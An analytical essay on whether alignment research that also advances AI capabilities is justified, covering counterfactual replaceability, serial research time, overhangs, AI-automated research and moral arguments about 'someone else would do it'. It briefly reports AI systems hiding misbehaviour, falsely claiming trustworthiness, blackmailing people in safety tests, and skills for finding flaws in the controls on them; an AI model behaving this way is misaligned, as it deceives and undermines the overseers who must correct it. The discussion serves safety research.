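A researcher who wants to do safety work that nobody else would do has to look for unusual ideas. If one of those ideas also makes AI more capable, other people probably wouldn't have produced that capabilities gain either, which undermines Sudhir's reason for discounting it.

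Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical alignment research, favours some theoretical work on agents. But in a footnote to an argument about the scarcity of time, he warns that when unusual research brings powerful AI closer, it tends to bring it closer by more than mainstream research does, because someone else is more likely to have reached a mainstream result a few months or years later.

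Suppose an unusual project has a 5% chance of producing a capabilities advance that nobody else would have made for four years, and a mainstream project has a 50% chance of producing an equally large advance that a rival would have made two months later. On average, the unusual project brings its advance forward by 2.4 months and the mainstream project by one month, so the unusual project does more damage, even though it has a 95% chance of doing none. Soares wants both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

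The monitoring method from earlier shows how much depends on this. It added one unit of alignment and eight of capabilities, and passed the net test because companies were about to build the same memory anyway. Suppose instead that only a tenth of each gain was coming anyway. With *R*, the rest of the world's ratio of alignment to capabilities progress, still at 0.2, the net change is

0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 8 = −0.54

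If nine-tenths of each gain were coming anyway, the change would be only −0.06. Originality makes the project nine times as harmful because both gains are equally original and the gross balance is bad. It would make the project nine times as beneficial if the gross balance were good.

A safety gain can be more original than its capabilities by-product when the two depend on different ideas. The monitoring method needed a new way to make plans readable, while companies already wanted the memory and knew roughly how to build it. The two gains are much harder to separate if the safety gain comes from a new understanding of intelligence or from designing a more powerful architecture. Sudhir gives both as examples of what a serious solution to alignment will involve, and they are among the cases where the capabilities gain is least likely to have happened anyway.

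The earlier argument for theory includes a similar warning. In the worst case, theoretical safety research supplies the one insight that makes a nearly general AI profitable but leaves it unsafe. Companies would probably not have done that research themselves, so the result could easily be worse than the worst case for empirical work.

People disagree about how often this has happened. One argument is that safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing capabilities but a much larger share of those advancing safety, so their effect on safety is probably more important. One critic objects that headcount is a poor guide, because safety-minded people helped create companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic when few others took general AI seriously. They could describe what advanced AI might look like, and some went on to build it. The critic also thinks Anthropic caught up from far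 behind partly because its staff took recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, more seriously than most researchers did.

The defender replied that this was specific to that period. General AI is now a common goal, so one more person who takes it seriously makes less difference. That seems right about the basic idea that general AI is worth building, but it doesn't apply to new ideas about how to build it, which may be as rare as before.

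### When AI systems do the research

The baseline should include what AI systems would do as well as what other people would do, because AI systems now do a growing part of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much of this work AI performs. By August, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Here "led" means Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude didn't do any of the measured work fully autonomously.

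IT之家 reports that Anthropic produced these figures by drawing about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each category, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings may reflect Claude's misjudgements, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

Other evidence supports this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude succeeded 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. AI was generating half of Google's new code by early 2026, according to figures cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

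Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of code AI writes or tasks it leads. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe its speed had doubled. If a rival would have needed a year to make an advance, doubling its speed would cut the wait to six months. AI had therefore shortened such delays by August 2026, though probably by less than half if rivals gained about as much from it as Anthropic did.

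Faster research makes capabilities gains more replaceable, because others will reach them sooner. The same is true of safety gains if AI systems speed up safety research equally. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. They also note that there is little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams.

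One forecast scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on how easily AI could speed them up. The scores combine the forecaster's judgements with ratings from three AI models. Capabilities research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21, so the forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times faster before safety research does. Alignment theory gets the lowest score, 4.04, mainly because it is hard to tell whether a new idea is right. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities get 5.93 and interpretability 5.53. The forecaster spent about a week on this and asks readers to give the results little weight.

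The forecast gives the most weight to two factors that nearly cancel out. Capabilities research has clearer feedback, but it also depends more on computing power, which extra AI researchers don't supply. If the weight on computing power more than doubled, safety research would come out ahead. A weight that large is plausible, since Mertens and colleagues attribute much of the best models' performance to computing power. The forecast is consistent with Chan and colleagues' view that safety is difficult to measure.

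If capabilities research speeds up before safety research, Sudhir's premise will for a time be more accurate than it is now. AI systems will quickly reproduce most capabilities advances, while people will still have to do much of the safety research, especially the theory. A human researcher who solves a theoretical problem during that time may bring the solution forward by years.

But a capabilities advance isn't necessarily harmless just because someone else would soon have made it. How much to discount its harm depends on what the displaced researchers do next, and AI agents can move on at once. 杨 reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at the same time in August 2026. If somebody publishes an advance that a thousand agents were working on, the company can give those agents another capabilities problem within minutes. The advance saves all their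 remaining work on the first problem, so it may speed up capabilities research almost as much as if no one else had been close to it.

Once AI systems can do most safety research too, safety gains will also become easier to replace. Anthony DiGiovanni raises this in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a response to people who give a low value to research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They reason that if alignment goes well, aligned AI systems can do this research later, and if it goes badly, there is little hope of influencing the future. DiGiovanni answers that the same reasoning applies to alignment, since OpenAI's alignment team mainly plans to hand alignment work to AI systems and Anthropic plans to do so in part. Anyone who discounts s-risk research because AI will do it later must discount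 alignment research as well. One reader replied that they already discount alignment research for this reason.

The right discount depends on when people need the result. Suppose human researchers would take ten years to solve a problem, but AI systems will solve it in three. Someone who solves it today brings the solution forward by three years instead of ten. If nobody needs it for five years, solving it now gains almost nothing.

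Research that people need before they can hand safety work over to AI systems is an exception. DiGiovanni's argument concerns systems that pose little or no risk of takeover, and somebody has to establish which systems meet that condition. A company can ask an AI system to check whether it is trustworthy, but an untrustworthy one might falsely report that it is. Until people have another way to find out, they can't count on AI systems to replace this part of safety research.

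## Whether time or researchers are in short supply

The ratio rule treats units of safety research as interchangeable. A paper passes if it takes two months of alignment work away from everyone else and contributes four months' worth. Soares objected to this way of counting in 2022, after hearing people defend their work by saying it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most work defended this way does more harm than good, because the time it uses up is scarcer than the labour it adds.

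### Soares's model

Some research has steps that must follow one another, so adding people can't shorten it. Soares calls the calendar time this research needs "serial time" and uses a toy model to illustrate why it matters.

Suppose aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, Soares says, 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the work correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years form four strands of 25 years each, and nobody can finish a strand faster. If advanced AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the strands with a year to spare. A project that brings AI two years closer leaves them a year short, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

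Soares takes his examples of serial work from mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like general relativity without spending years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation knows the field well enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join. Observing how current systems behave is much easier to divide among researchers, and he places a lot of modern alignment work between these two kinds.

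He therefore thinks that people who offer two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities progress are mostly using up serial time to gain parallel labour, which was never the bottleneck. This is partly why he favours theoretical work on agents, which he thinks progresses more serially.

### Arrival in 10, 26 and 40 years

Losing two years is fatal if arrival is 26 years away, but Soares chose that number to make the point. The table compares it with an earlier and a later arrival.

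| AI would arrive in | The strands without the project | The strands if AI comes two years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years short | 17 years short |
| 26 years | Finished with 1 year to spare | 1 year short |
| 40 years | Finished with 15 years to spare | Finished with 13 years to spare |

If AI arrives in 10 years, alignment fails either way, so neither the project's acceleration of AI nor its parallel work changes the outcome. If AI arrives in 40 years, the strands have enough time to finish, and the parallel work may decide the outcome. Suppose the field completes 20 person-years of parallel work a year. After 40 years it has done 800 of the 900 it needs. If the project brings AI forward to year 38, the field does only 760, so the project must contribute at least 140 for the total to reach 900. A project that contributes 150 turns failure into success. In this case labour is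 scarce, and the ratio rule gives the right answer.

The loss of two years is decisive only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If *T* is the time until AI arrives, *S* the serial time alignment needs and *δ* the time shift, then

chance that the lost time is decisive = P(*S* ≤ *T* < *S* + *δ*)

If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, that chance is 4% for a two-year shift and about 1 in 3,650 for a five-day shift. A 1% jump in capability causes a five-day shift if capability doubles every year. Both figures assume that the parallel work gets done and nothing else goes wrong. Even the smaller chance of causing a catastrophe is a serious risk for one paper to carry, but the paper might have a larger chance of preventing one.

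Protection in the model is also all-or-nothing. If a strand that is 24 years along already gives most of the protection, losing two years does some harm in many more cases but is fatal in fewer.

Soares wrote in 2022 that AI was more likely than not to arrive before "decades" had passed, but that he expected more time in the cases where alignment succeeds. His argument needs that qualification, because the lost years matter only where the strands had a chance of finishing. Somebody who expects AI within ten years and thinks the strands take 25 years needs a delay of at least 15 years, or a way to do the serial work faster. Avoiding a two-year loss would not be enough.

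### Whether the work has to happen in order

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where FAI means friendly AI. According to a summary, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, he thought faster economic growth was probably bad for the world. He reasoned that safety insights build on one another more than AI insights in general do, so a richer world with more researchers would speed up AI more than safety.

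One defender of the argument put the odds that safety contains such problems at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. One example was how to keep an AI system's goals stable while it improves itself, which may depend on properties of the whole system. Another was how to give it the right goals to begin with. The odds were a personal judgement, and the defender admitted that this question was part of the argument's main weakness.

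Evidence is hard to find. The forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* calls the claim intuitive but reports finding no article that explains it. One answer pointed to an interview in which Christiano seems to reject it. Another sceptic doubts that alignment can make serial progress while capabilities stand still, comparing it to nuclear fusion, where people can't work out how to make a reactor safe separately from how to make it run.

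AI systems may also shorten serial time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, a 25-year strand would take ten months. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* notes that today's AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve in METR's tests.

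Those are mostly software tasks, though, and a new theory of how minds pursue goals is much harder to check. A model that learned from the existing literature might also start with the same mistaken concepts, which is the problem Soares expects a new generation to solve. People would still have to decide whether to trust the result. Redwood Research expects them to need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safety research, however fast the AI systems are.

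### Waiting for systems worth studying

Christiano has nearly the opposite view of when time is valuable. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people have systems that are much closer to being dangerous, because they can then study deception and similar failures directly. He didn't see major harm in releasing something like ChatGPT a week earlier, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk.

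Christiano also argues that holding back ordinary improvements such as RLHF creates an overhang. People underestimate what AI can do for longer, which slows progress at first but makes it faster and more abrupt when they discover their mistake. Similarly, if companies spend less on training now, they have more room to increase spending suddenly later, and he would much rather that the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

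Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and safety researchers do one unit of useful work a year while systems are far from dangerous and ten a year once systems are close. If companies draw out new capabilities as soon as they can, systems are close for the last three years, and researchers do 7 + 30 = 37 units. If companies hold back and the gains arrive all at once, systems are close for only the last year, and researchers do 9 + 10 = 19 units.

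*What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help make us safer?* quotes a critic who lists a cruder version of the argument as a bad one. According to this version, capabilities research is slower now than it would be in a future with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain, so doing it now gives safety researchers longer to learn from it.

Soares considers a capabilities researcher who makes this case and promises to stop short of disaster. The researcher expects the best minds and plenty of money to turn to alignment once a misaligned system exists, so that even a few calendar years will contain a huge number of researcher-years. Soares replies that this helps only if little of the work must be done in sequence. He also doubts that many calendar years will remain, because several groups will make the same discoveries, researchers will have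 published most of the important ideas, and some people will convince themselves that it is safe to continue.

One reader, who asked Soares for numbers, thought the key variable was the time between understanding the basic shape of general AI and building a strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that time was worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Keeping real systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen that time. Another reader expected people to build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, so there would be no such period to lengthen.

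### When closing an overhang helps

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is not clearly different from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique. Once it became public, companies trained models to reason this way, and the models became much more capable. Conjecture also pointed out that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, so each advance is a gamble.

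Shah did not consider the first point a rebuttal, because Christiano had already made it. Discovering a capability early closes an overhang, and Christiano counts this as a benefit to set against the lost time. Shah also asked why Conjecture thought that keeping the technique obscure had slowed progress "drastically". Shah and Conjecture therefore disagree about the size of each effect, which the example above can help illustrate. If drawing out capabilities early also attracts investors, and dangerous AI arrives in year eight instead of year ten, researchers do 7 + 10 = 17 units of work, slightly fewer than the 19 they would have done if companies had held back. Early release loses its advantage once it brings dangerous AI forward by 1.8 years.

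This is why it matters so much that somebody else would have closed the overhang anyway, and that an early look attracts no new money or ideas. The commenter who set those two conditions also gave an extreme case in which closing an overhang is the only step left before general AI. Closing it then starts the danger at once and gives researchers no extra time with nearly dangerous systems. The commenter thought the benefit of closing an overhang was usually much smaller than the harm from losing time, and Shah wanted an argument for this instead of an assertion.

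RLHF meets the first condition well, since companies would probably have developed it eventually. It meets the second less well if Habryka is even partly right about the money that followed ChatGPT.

### How much safety research has needed stronger models

If safety research depends on the strongest available models, slowing capabilities progress also slows safety research. A 2026 analysis looked for this dependence in 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected from three annual reviews of technical safety research. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, read each one and was able to score 477 of them on how much their central result depended on frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the time.

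| Score | What the central result needed | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | Formal definitions of how a system can game its reward | 12.4% |
| 2 | Only models behind the frontier | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama-2-7B and smaller networks | 52.0% |
| 3 | Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones improved the work | Tests of whether AI agents will blackmail people | 32.9% |
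| 4 | A frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about its safety rules | 2.7% |

Scores varied widely between fields, with a median of 3 for evaluations, 2 for interpretability and 1 for theory. About 86% of interpretability papers scored 1 or 2, and none of the 43 theory papers scored above 2. Research on controlling and monitoring untrusted systems had the largest share of frontier-dependent papers, at 8.9%, probably because a weak model can't do much to resist the controls.

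More influential papers depended more on strong models. Among the quarter with the most citations a year, the median score rose from 2 to 3 and the frontier-dependent share from 2.7% to 7.3%. But the field as a whole didn't become more dependent on frontier models, and the share of papers with a score of 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. That fall is weak evidence of a trend, since only five of the 268 papers from 2025 scored 4.

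The scoring is rough, but the main result seems to hold. The analyst scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the model on five. They differed by one level on the other five, and neither gave any of those a 4. Even with instructions that favoured frontier dependence, the model gave a 4 to only 5 of 100 sampled papers.

These scores suggest that most kinds of published safety research could continue for some time if companies stopped training stronger models. They don't show that the same research would exist if capabilities had stopped improving in 2019, because a model behind the frontier in 2025 may have been far ahead of anything available six years earlier. One of the models that blackmailed people in the tests was DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Work like these tests gets a 3 because it didn't need the very best model, but it did need years of capabilities progress. The share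 of papers scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, which fits the arrival of capable chat models, although other changes in the field could also explain it.

The analysis can't measure research that nobody did for lack of a suitable model, or unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably depends most on frontier models. It also doesn't directly test Christiano's claim, because he was predicting where the most valuable work would come from, and much of that work may not have been done yet.

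### What happens at double speed

Even if Christiano is right that safety researchers need advanced systems, getting those systems sooner doesn't necessarily help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider a country or company that races to build artificial general intelligence and so develops AI twice as fast. Researchers then have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they have done less safety research by the time AI reaches each level of capability.

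To put this in symbols, let *q*(*C*) be the amount of safety work people do in a year when capability is at level *C*, and *f*(*C*) the speed at which capability grows. Then

safety work done before level *L* = ∫ *q*(*C*)/*f*(*C*) d*C*, from today's level to *L*

Doubling *f* halves the total, even if stronger models make safety researchers far more productive. Racing could still increase the total if it more than doubled *q*, perhaps by bringing much more money into safety. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to draw people and AI labour away from safety.

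They also point to slow work outside the laboratory. Legislatures need time to debate and pass laws, rival states to reach agreements, and institutions to adapt. Better AI may speed these processes up a little, but not at will. Much safety research also depends on somebody being able to stop AI development. For example, a test showing that the next model is too dangerous is of little use if the company will train it anyway.

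Models of the last stage before superhuman AI suggest how much time a slowdown might add. In Gan's 18-month baseline, halving capabilities research delays the end of that stage by 4.1 months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same kind of model and assumes that safety research can continue during a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), part of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model, regardless of how fast the step is, so extra months reduce that part only through what researchers learn in them. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The paper cites Amodei's argument that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which would mean that losing a month now sets the research back more than losing one then.

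### Speeding up the AI that would help

In 2026 researchers debated a more deliberate strategy of advancing the specific capabilities that AI systems need for alignment research. Redwood Research favours this in its plan for handing safety work over to AI. Such systems would have to be good at messy conceptual problems, philosophy and judging strategy with little feedback, and companies may not prioritise these skills. If AI systems acquire them sooner, people can hand safety work over to weaker systems, which are less likely to be secretly working against them. Redwood Research admits that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

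The gap that matters here is between the date when AI can do safety research and the date when it becomes dangerous. Suppose those dates are 24 and 30 months away, and that safety research produces one unit of progress a month before AI can do it and ten a month afterwards. The total is then 24 + 60 = 84 units. A project that brings the first date forward by three months and the second by one raises the total to 21 + 80 = 101. If it brings both forward by three months, the total falls to 21 + 60 = 81. As one commenter remarked, if alignment researchers only wanted more helpful AI, they could just wait six months.

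A critic of the strategy expects the two dates to move together, because many of the same weaknesses hold back both AI research and alignment research, including poor judgement on questions that have no checkable answer. Asking models to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, led to reasoning models. The critic also doubts that skill is the main obstacle, because nobody can hand research to a system they don't trust. If people can't trust the AI in the example, research stays at one unit a month and the project cuts the total from 30 units to 29. Campaigns for a pause and work on ways to verify a treaty would have less time.

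A researcher who works on making models better at philosophy replied that the overlap is small. The few remaining speakers of Ainu, a rare language of Japan, could make models much better at Ainu without making them better at everything people discuss in it. Likewise, recording philosophers' discussions as training data needn't produce a training method that companies can use elsewhere. AI companies also push so hard on general abilities that an outsider is unlikely to add much to them. The researcher saw a more serious danger in skills that would help an AI system take over but that no company is trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the controls on it. The same counterfactual argument counts against work on these skills, because nobody else would have produced them soon.

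The critic found it hard to believe that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning but can't affect general capabilities because companies have already found all the easy gains. Both claims can be true if companies have neglected conceptual reasoning and improvements in it transfer poorly to other tasks. Researchers could measure this transfer by training a model on philosophy and testing it on AI research.

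### How the answers change the tests

If serial time is scarce, the differential test should give little credit to alignment work that a larger team could do later. At a ratio *R* of 0.2, the monitoring method's 0.9 units of new alignment outweighed the 0.16 units of lost time. The project fails the test if all 0.9 units are parallel work that somebody could catch up on, but passes easily if they are a step that is holding up the slowest strand.

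The counterfactual test changes too, because short delays matter more. A capabilities advance that a rival would have made two months later still leaves two months less for safety work, and extra researchers can't make up for that lost time. But finishing a step in the slowest strand of safety work two months early brings the whole solution forward by two months, so the work can be worth doing even if someone else would have done it soon after. Finishing a step two months early in a strand with years to spare doesn't bring the solution forward at all.

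The choice of *R* matters more if progress in safety depends mainly on having advanced systems to study. Suppose the ratio is 0.2 now and will be 2 just before AI becomes dangerous. If it rises because better systems make safety research more productive, a small jump in capability today skips some work at today's ratio of 0.2, and the monitoring project's net change is still +0.74. If it rises because the safety field grows each year regardless of which systems exist, an earlier deadline cuts off the last and most productive stretch of work. The project's 0.8 units of new capabilities then means losing 1.6 units of alignment, and its net change is −0.7.

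AI systems that can do safety research would make labour plentiful, but only for as long as people can use them safely. During that period, a capabilities advance could prevent much safety work from being done, even if a rival would have made the same advance only weeks later.

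## Whether "someone else would do it" justifies harmful work

A researcher may be right that a rival is about to make the same dangerous advance and still doubt that this justifies going ahead. Moral philosophers were already discussing this excuse in the 1970s, with weapons research as one of their main examples.

### George's job offer

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George's health is poor, his children are small, and his wife has to work, which puts the family under strain. An older chemist can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist answers that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone with no such scruples who will pursue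 the work more zealously.

George has a better excuse than most people who say that somebody else would do it. If he would do six units of weapons research a year and his replacement would do ten, his taking the job would reduce the total by four units a year. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would tell him to take it, especially since his family needs the money.

Williams objected that utilitarians find this answer obvious. They hold George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, which rules out the idea that people are especially responsible for their own acts. They also expect George to set aside one of his deepest convictions because of how keen a stranger is. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

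Consequentialists can reply that George's integrity does not help the people those weapons might kill. Peter Railton gave a subtler answer in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He argued that people with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who recalculate for every decision, so a consequentialist can approve of someone who keeps a commitment even when breaking it would have had a slightly better result.

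The story also assumes a lot. Williams tells us who the replacement is and how hard that person would work, but a real George would be guessing about a stranger. He would also have to keep working slowly for years in a laboratory that promotes its keenest chemists.

### The bandits and the beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) noted in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that most of us don't take "If I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously as an excuse. But he found it very hard to refute if you think moral decisions should depend mainly or entirely on consequences.

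The argument that someone else would do it belongs to a family of arguments that one person's act is too insignificant to matter. Glover answered some of the others with a principle of divisibility. Suppose 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now claim to have made no noticeable difference to anybody. Under Glover's principle, if stealing 100 beans deprives someone of lunch, then stealing one bean does a hundredth of that harm, even if nobody can notice it. Each bandit still takes 100 beans, so each does as much harm as the week before.

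Much capabilities work resembles the second week. An advance that brings dangerous AI four hours closer makes no noticeable difference to anyone, but that doesn't mean its harm is zero.

But the principle doesn't help when someone else would step in. If a bandit stays at home and a substitute takes the same hundred beans, the villagers are no better off. Refusing might still have side effects. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", so one scientist who turns down weapons work may make it easier for the next to refuse.

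Accepting the excuse could also lead people to rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it made no difference. According to the notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover discusses the solution of keeping the idea "esoteric", so that only a few people know of it. That wouldn't work for AI researchers, who have been making the argument in public for years.

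Another objection is about fairness. According to the notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), people who care about fairness think being unfair is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Suppose nine safety teams hold back a training trick and a tenth publishes it. The tenth team gains a paper and some reputation from the others' restraint. The nine can fairly complain, even if a company was going to find the trick that week anyway.

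### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither shooter could have prevented the death by holding fire. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference itself. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here includes both shooters but no bystanders.

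The ten safety teams that all publish the same trick fit this description well, because the trick would have been delayed only if all ten had withheld it. George's case fits less well, because only one chemist takes the job and the other does nothing that could combine with George's work to cause harm.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences, and distinguishes objective rightness from subjective rightness, which depends on what the person acting believes. This distinction helps with the shooters, since neither can be sure that the other will hit. If the second shooter has a 5% chance of missing, the first one's shot adds 0.05 expected deaths, which is enough to make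 it wrong. A safety team that says a rival will "certainly" publish should allow for similar doubt.

But if the first shooter somehow were certain, act consequentialists could find nothing wrong with the effects of that shot. Some philosophers see this as a reason to look beyond effects. Christine Tiefensee's *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference* (2019) considers climate change, poverty and elections, where one person's act seems to change nothing, and denies that this lack of effect matters morally. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a harmful joint project are accountable for it, whatever difference they make. On Kutz's view, an engineer who joins a team building something dangerous can't escape responsibility by saying that another applicant would have taken the job.

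### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide responsibility without asking who made the difference. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it for dividing the credit or blame for what several people do.

Imagine that the members of a group join one at a time. Each member's contribution is the change in the total when they join, which depends on who is already there. The Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every possible order of joining. A group of *n* members has *n*! orders (1 × 2 × … × *n*), so

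Shapley share of *i* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* + *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *P* is the set of members who joined before *i*, *v* is the total a set of members would produce by itself, and the sum covers all joining orders.

Suppose either of two laboratories, A and B, could cause a harm of 10 alone, and the second to join adds nothing to it. If A joins first, it contributes 10 and B contributes 0. If B joins first, the numbers swap. Averaged over the two orders, each laboratory contributes 5. If the harm instead requires both laboratories, the first to join contributes 0 and the second contributes 10, so each again averages 5.

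| | Harm from A alone | Harm from B alone | Harm from both | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| It takes both | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The harm is 10 in both cases, but the counterfactual impacts add up to 0 in the first and 20 in the second. Shapley shares always add up to the total, and members who contribute equally get equal shares.

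Both properties are useful for assigning blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which is 10 million units. Each of the ten has a counterfactual impact of zero because the other nine would have released it anyway. Their Shapley shares are 1 million each, so the group is still responsible for all the damage.

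The shares can still be odd. Sempere calculates that when an organisation has one post and two idle applicants, the organisation's share of the result is two-thirds and each applicant's is a sixth. If we apply this to George's laboratory, the chemist who stays away gets the same sixth as the one who makes weapons, because the formula uses what people could contribute instead of what they did. The shares also depend on how we count the members. If one of the two laboratories in the first row splits into two companies, each still able to cause the harm alone, the other laboratory's share falls from 5 to 3.3, though its own work hasn't changed.

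Sempere goes further and recommends using Shapley shares to decide what to do. In one example, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Someone who maximises counterfactual impact will choose the joint project, because its whole value depends on each member. If everyone does this, the total is 100. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise their shares will work separately and produce 200.

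Judging work by each laboratory's share of the harm works when everyone chooses at once and by the same rule. It can mislead a single laboratory whose decision won't affect the other laboratory's. Suppose its work also leads to a new medicine. In the first row of the table, the other laboratory will cause the harm anyway, so if the medicine is worth 3, going ahead makes the world better off by 3. But the laboratory's share of the harm is 5, so judging by its share would lead it to stop. In the second row, the laboratory could prevent the whole harm of 10 by refusing, so if the medicine is worth 7, going ahead leaves the world worse off by 3. But its share is again 5, so the work would appear to do 2 units of good.

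Parfit had already rejected a similar way of counting in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of the 1984 book. In one example, it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available. One of the five could instead save ten other people alone. If each member of a team of four gets credit for a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives, joining the team seems better than saving the ten. But the other four will save the miners anyway, so if the fifth person joins them, the ten die and no more miners are saved. Similarly, a laboratory could deserve half the blame for a harm that it can't reduce by stopping.

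### If every safety researcher reasons this way

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture raised a related worry about safety researchers who discount their own contributions to AI capabilities. It called their reasoning "dangerous decision theory" because their small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned the same way.

If each of 200 researchers brings dangerous AI five days closer, together they bring it 1,000 days closer. But a researcher who honestly weighs their five days against the benefit of the work has already counted their part of the 1,000. If the benefits add up the same way and outweigh the harm for each project, they outweigh it for all 200. So the objection applies to researchers who round five days down to nothing. It also applies to cases like the ten teams, where each is right that its own paper changes nothing.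 A team that expects the others to reason the same way and reach the same decision has some reason to choose as if it were deciding for all ten.

One commenter on the post estimated how much the whole safety field speeds up capabilities. The commenter assumed that safety researchers are 1–10% of all AI researchers and that each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly, so together they produce about 0.1–1% of capabilities progress. If bringing capabilities forward by a month does ten times as much harm as bringing safety research forward by a month does good, the harm comes to 1–10% of the value of the field's safety work. After further corrections, the commenter put the harm at about 1% of that value. Avoiding 30% of safety topics, by contrast, would reduce the field's output by much more than 30%.

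The estimate of one-tenth is the least certain number. The commenter thought many people in the safety community would put it closer to one, and closer to ten for good alignment work. If it were ten, the harm would be between one and ten times the value of the safety work.

Conjecture also pointed out that one group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else. Suppose ten groups have the same result, which they ought to hold back, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It makes the excuse that someone else would do it partly true, since for each group there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will release the result. If a release required two groups to agree, the overall chance would fall from 65% to 26%.

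Conjecture's last argument was that people will find reasons for capabilities work faster than reasons against it, because investors' money, publications, prestige and excitement about new models all reward it. Most people want strong evidence before they accept that a theft was necessary. Conjecture wanted a similar standard for deliberately advancing AI, so that a merely convincing case would not be enough.

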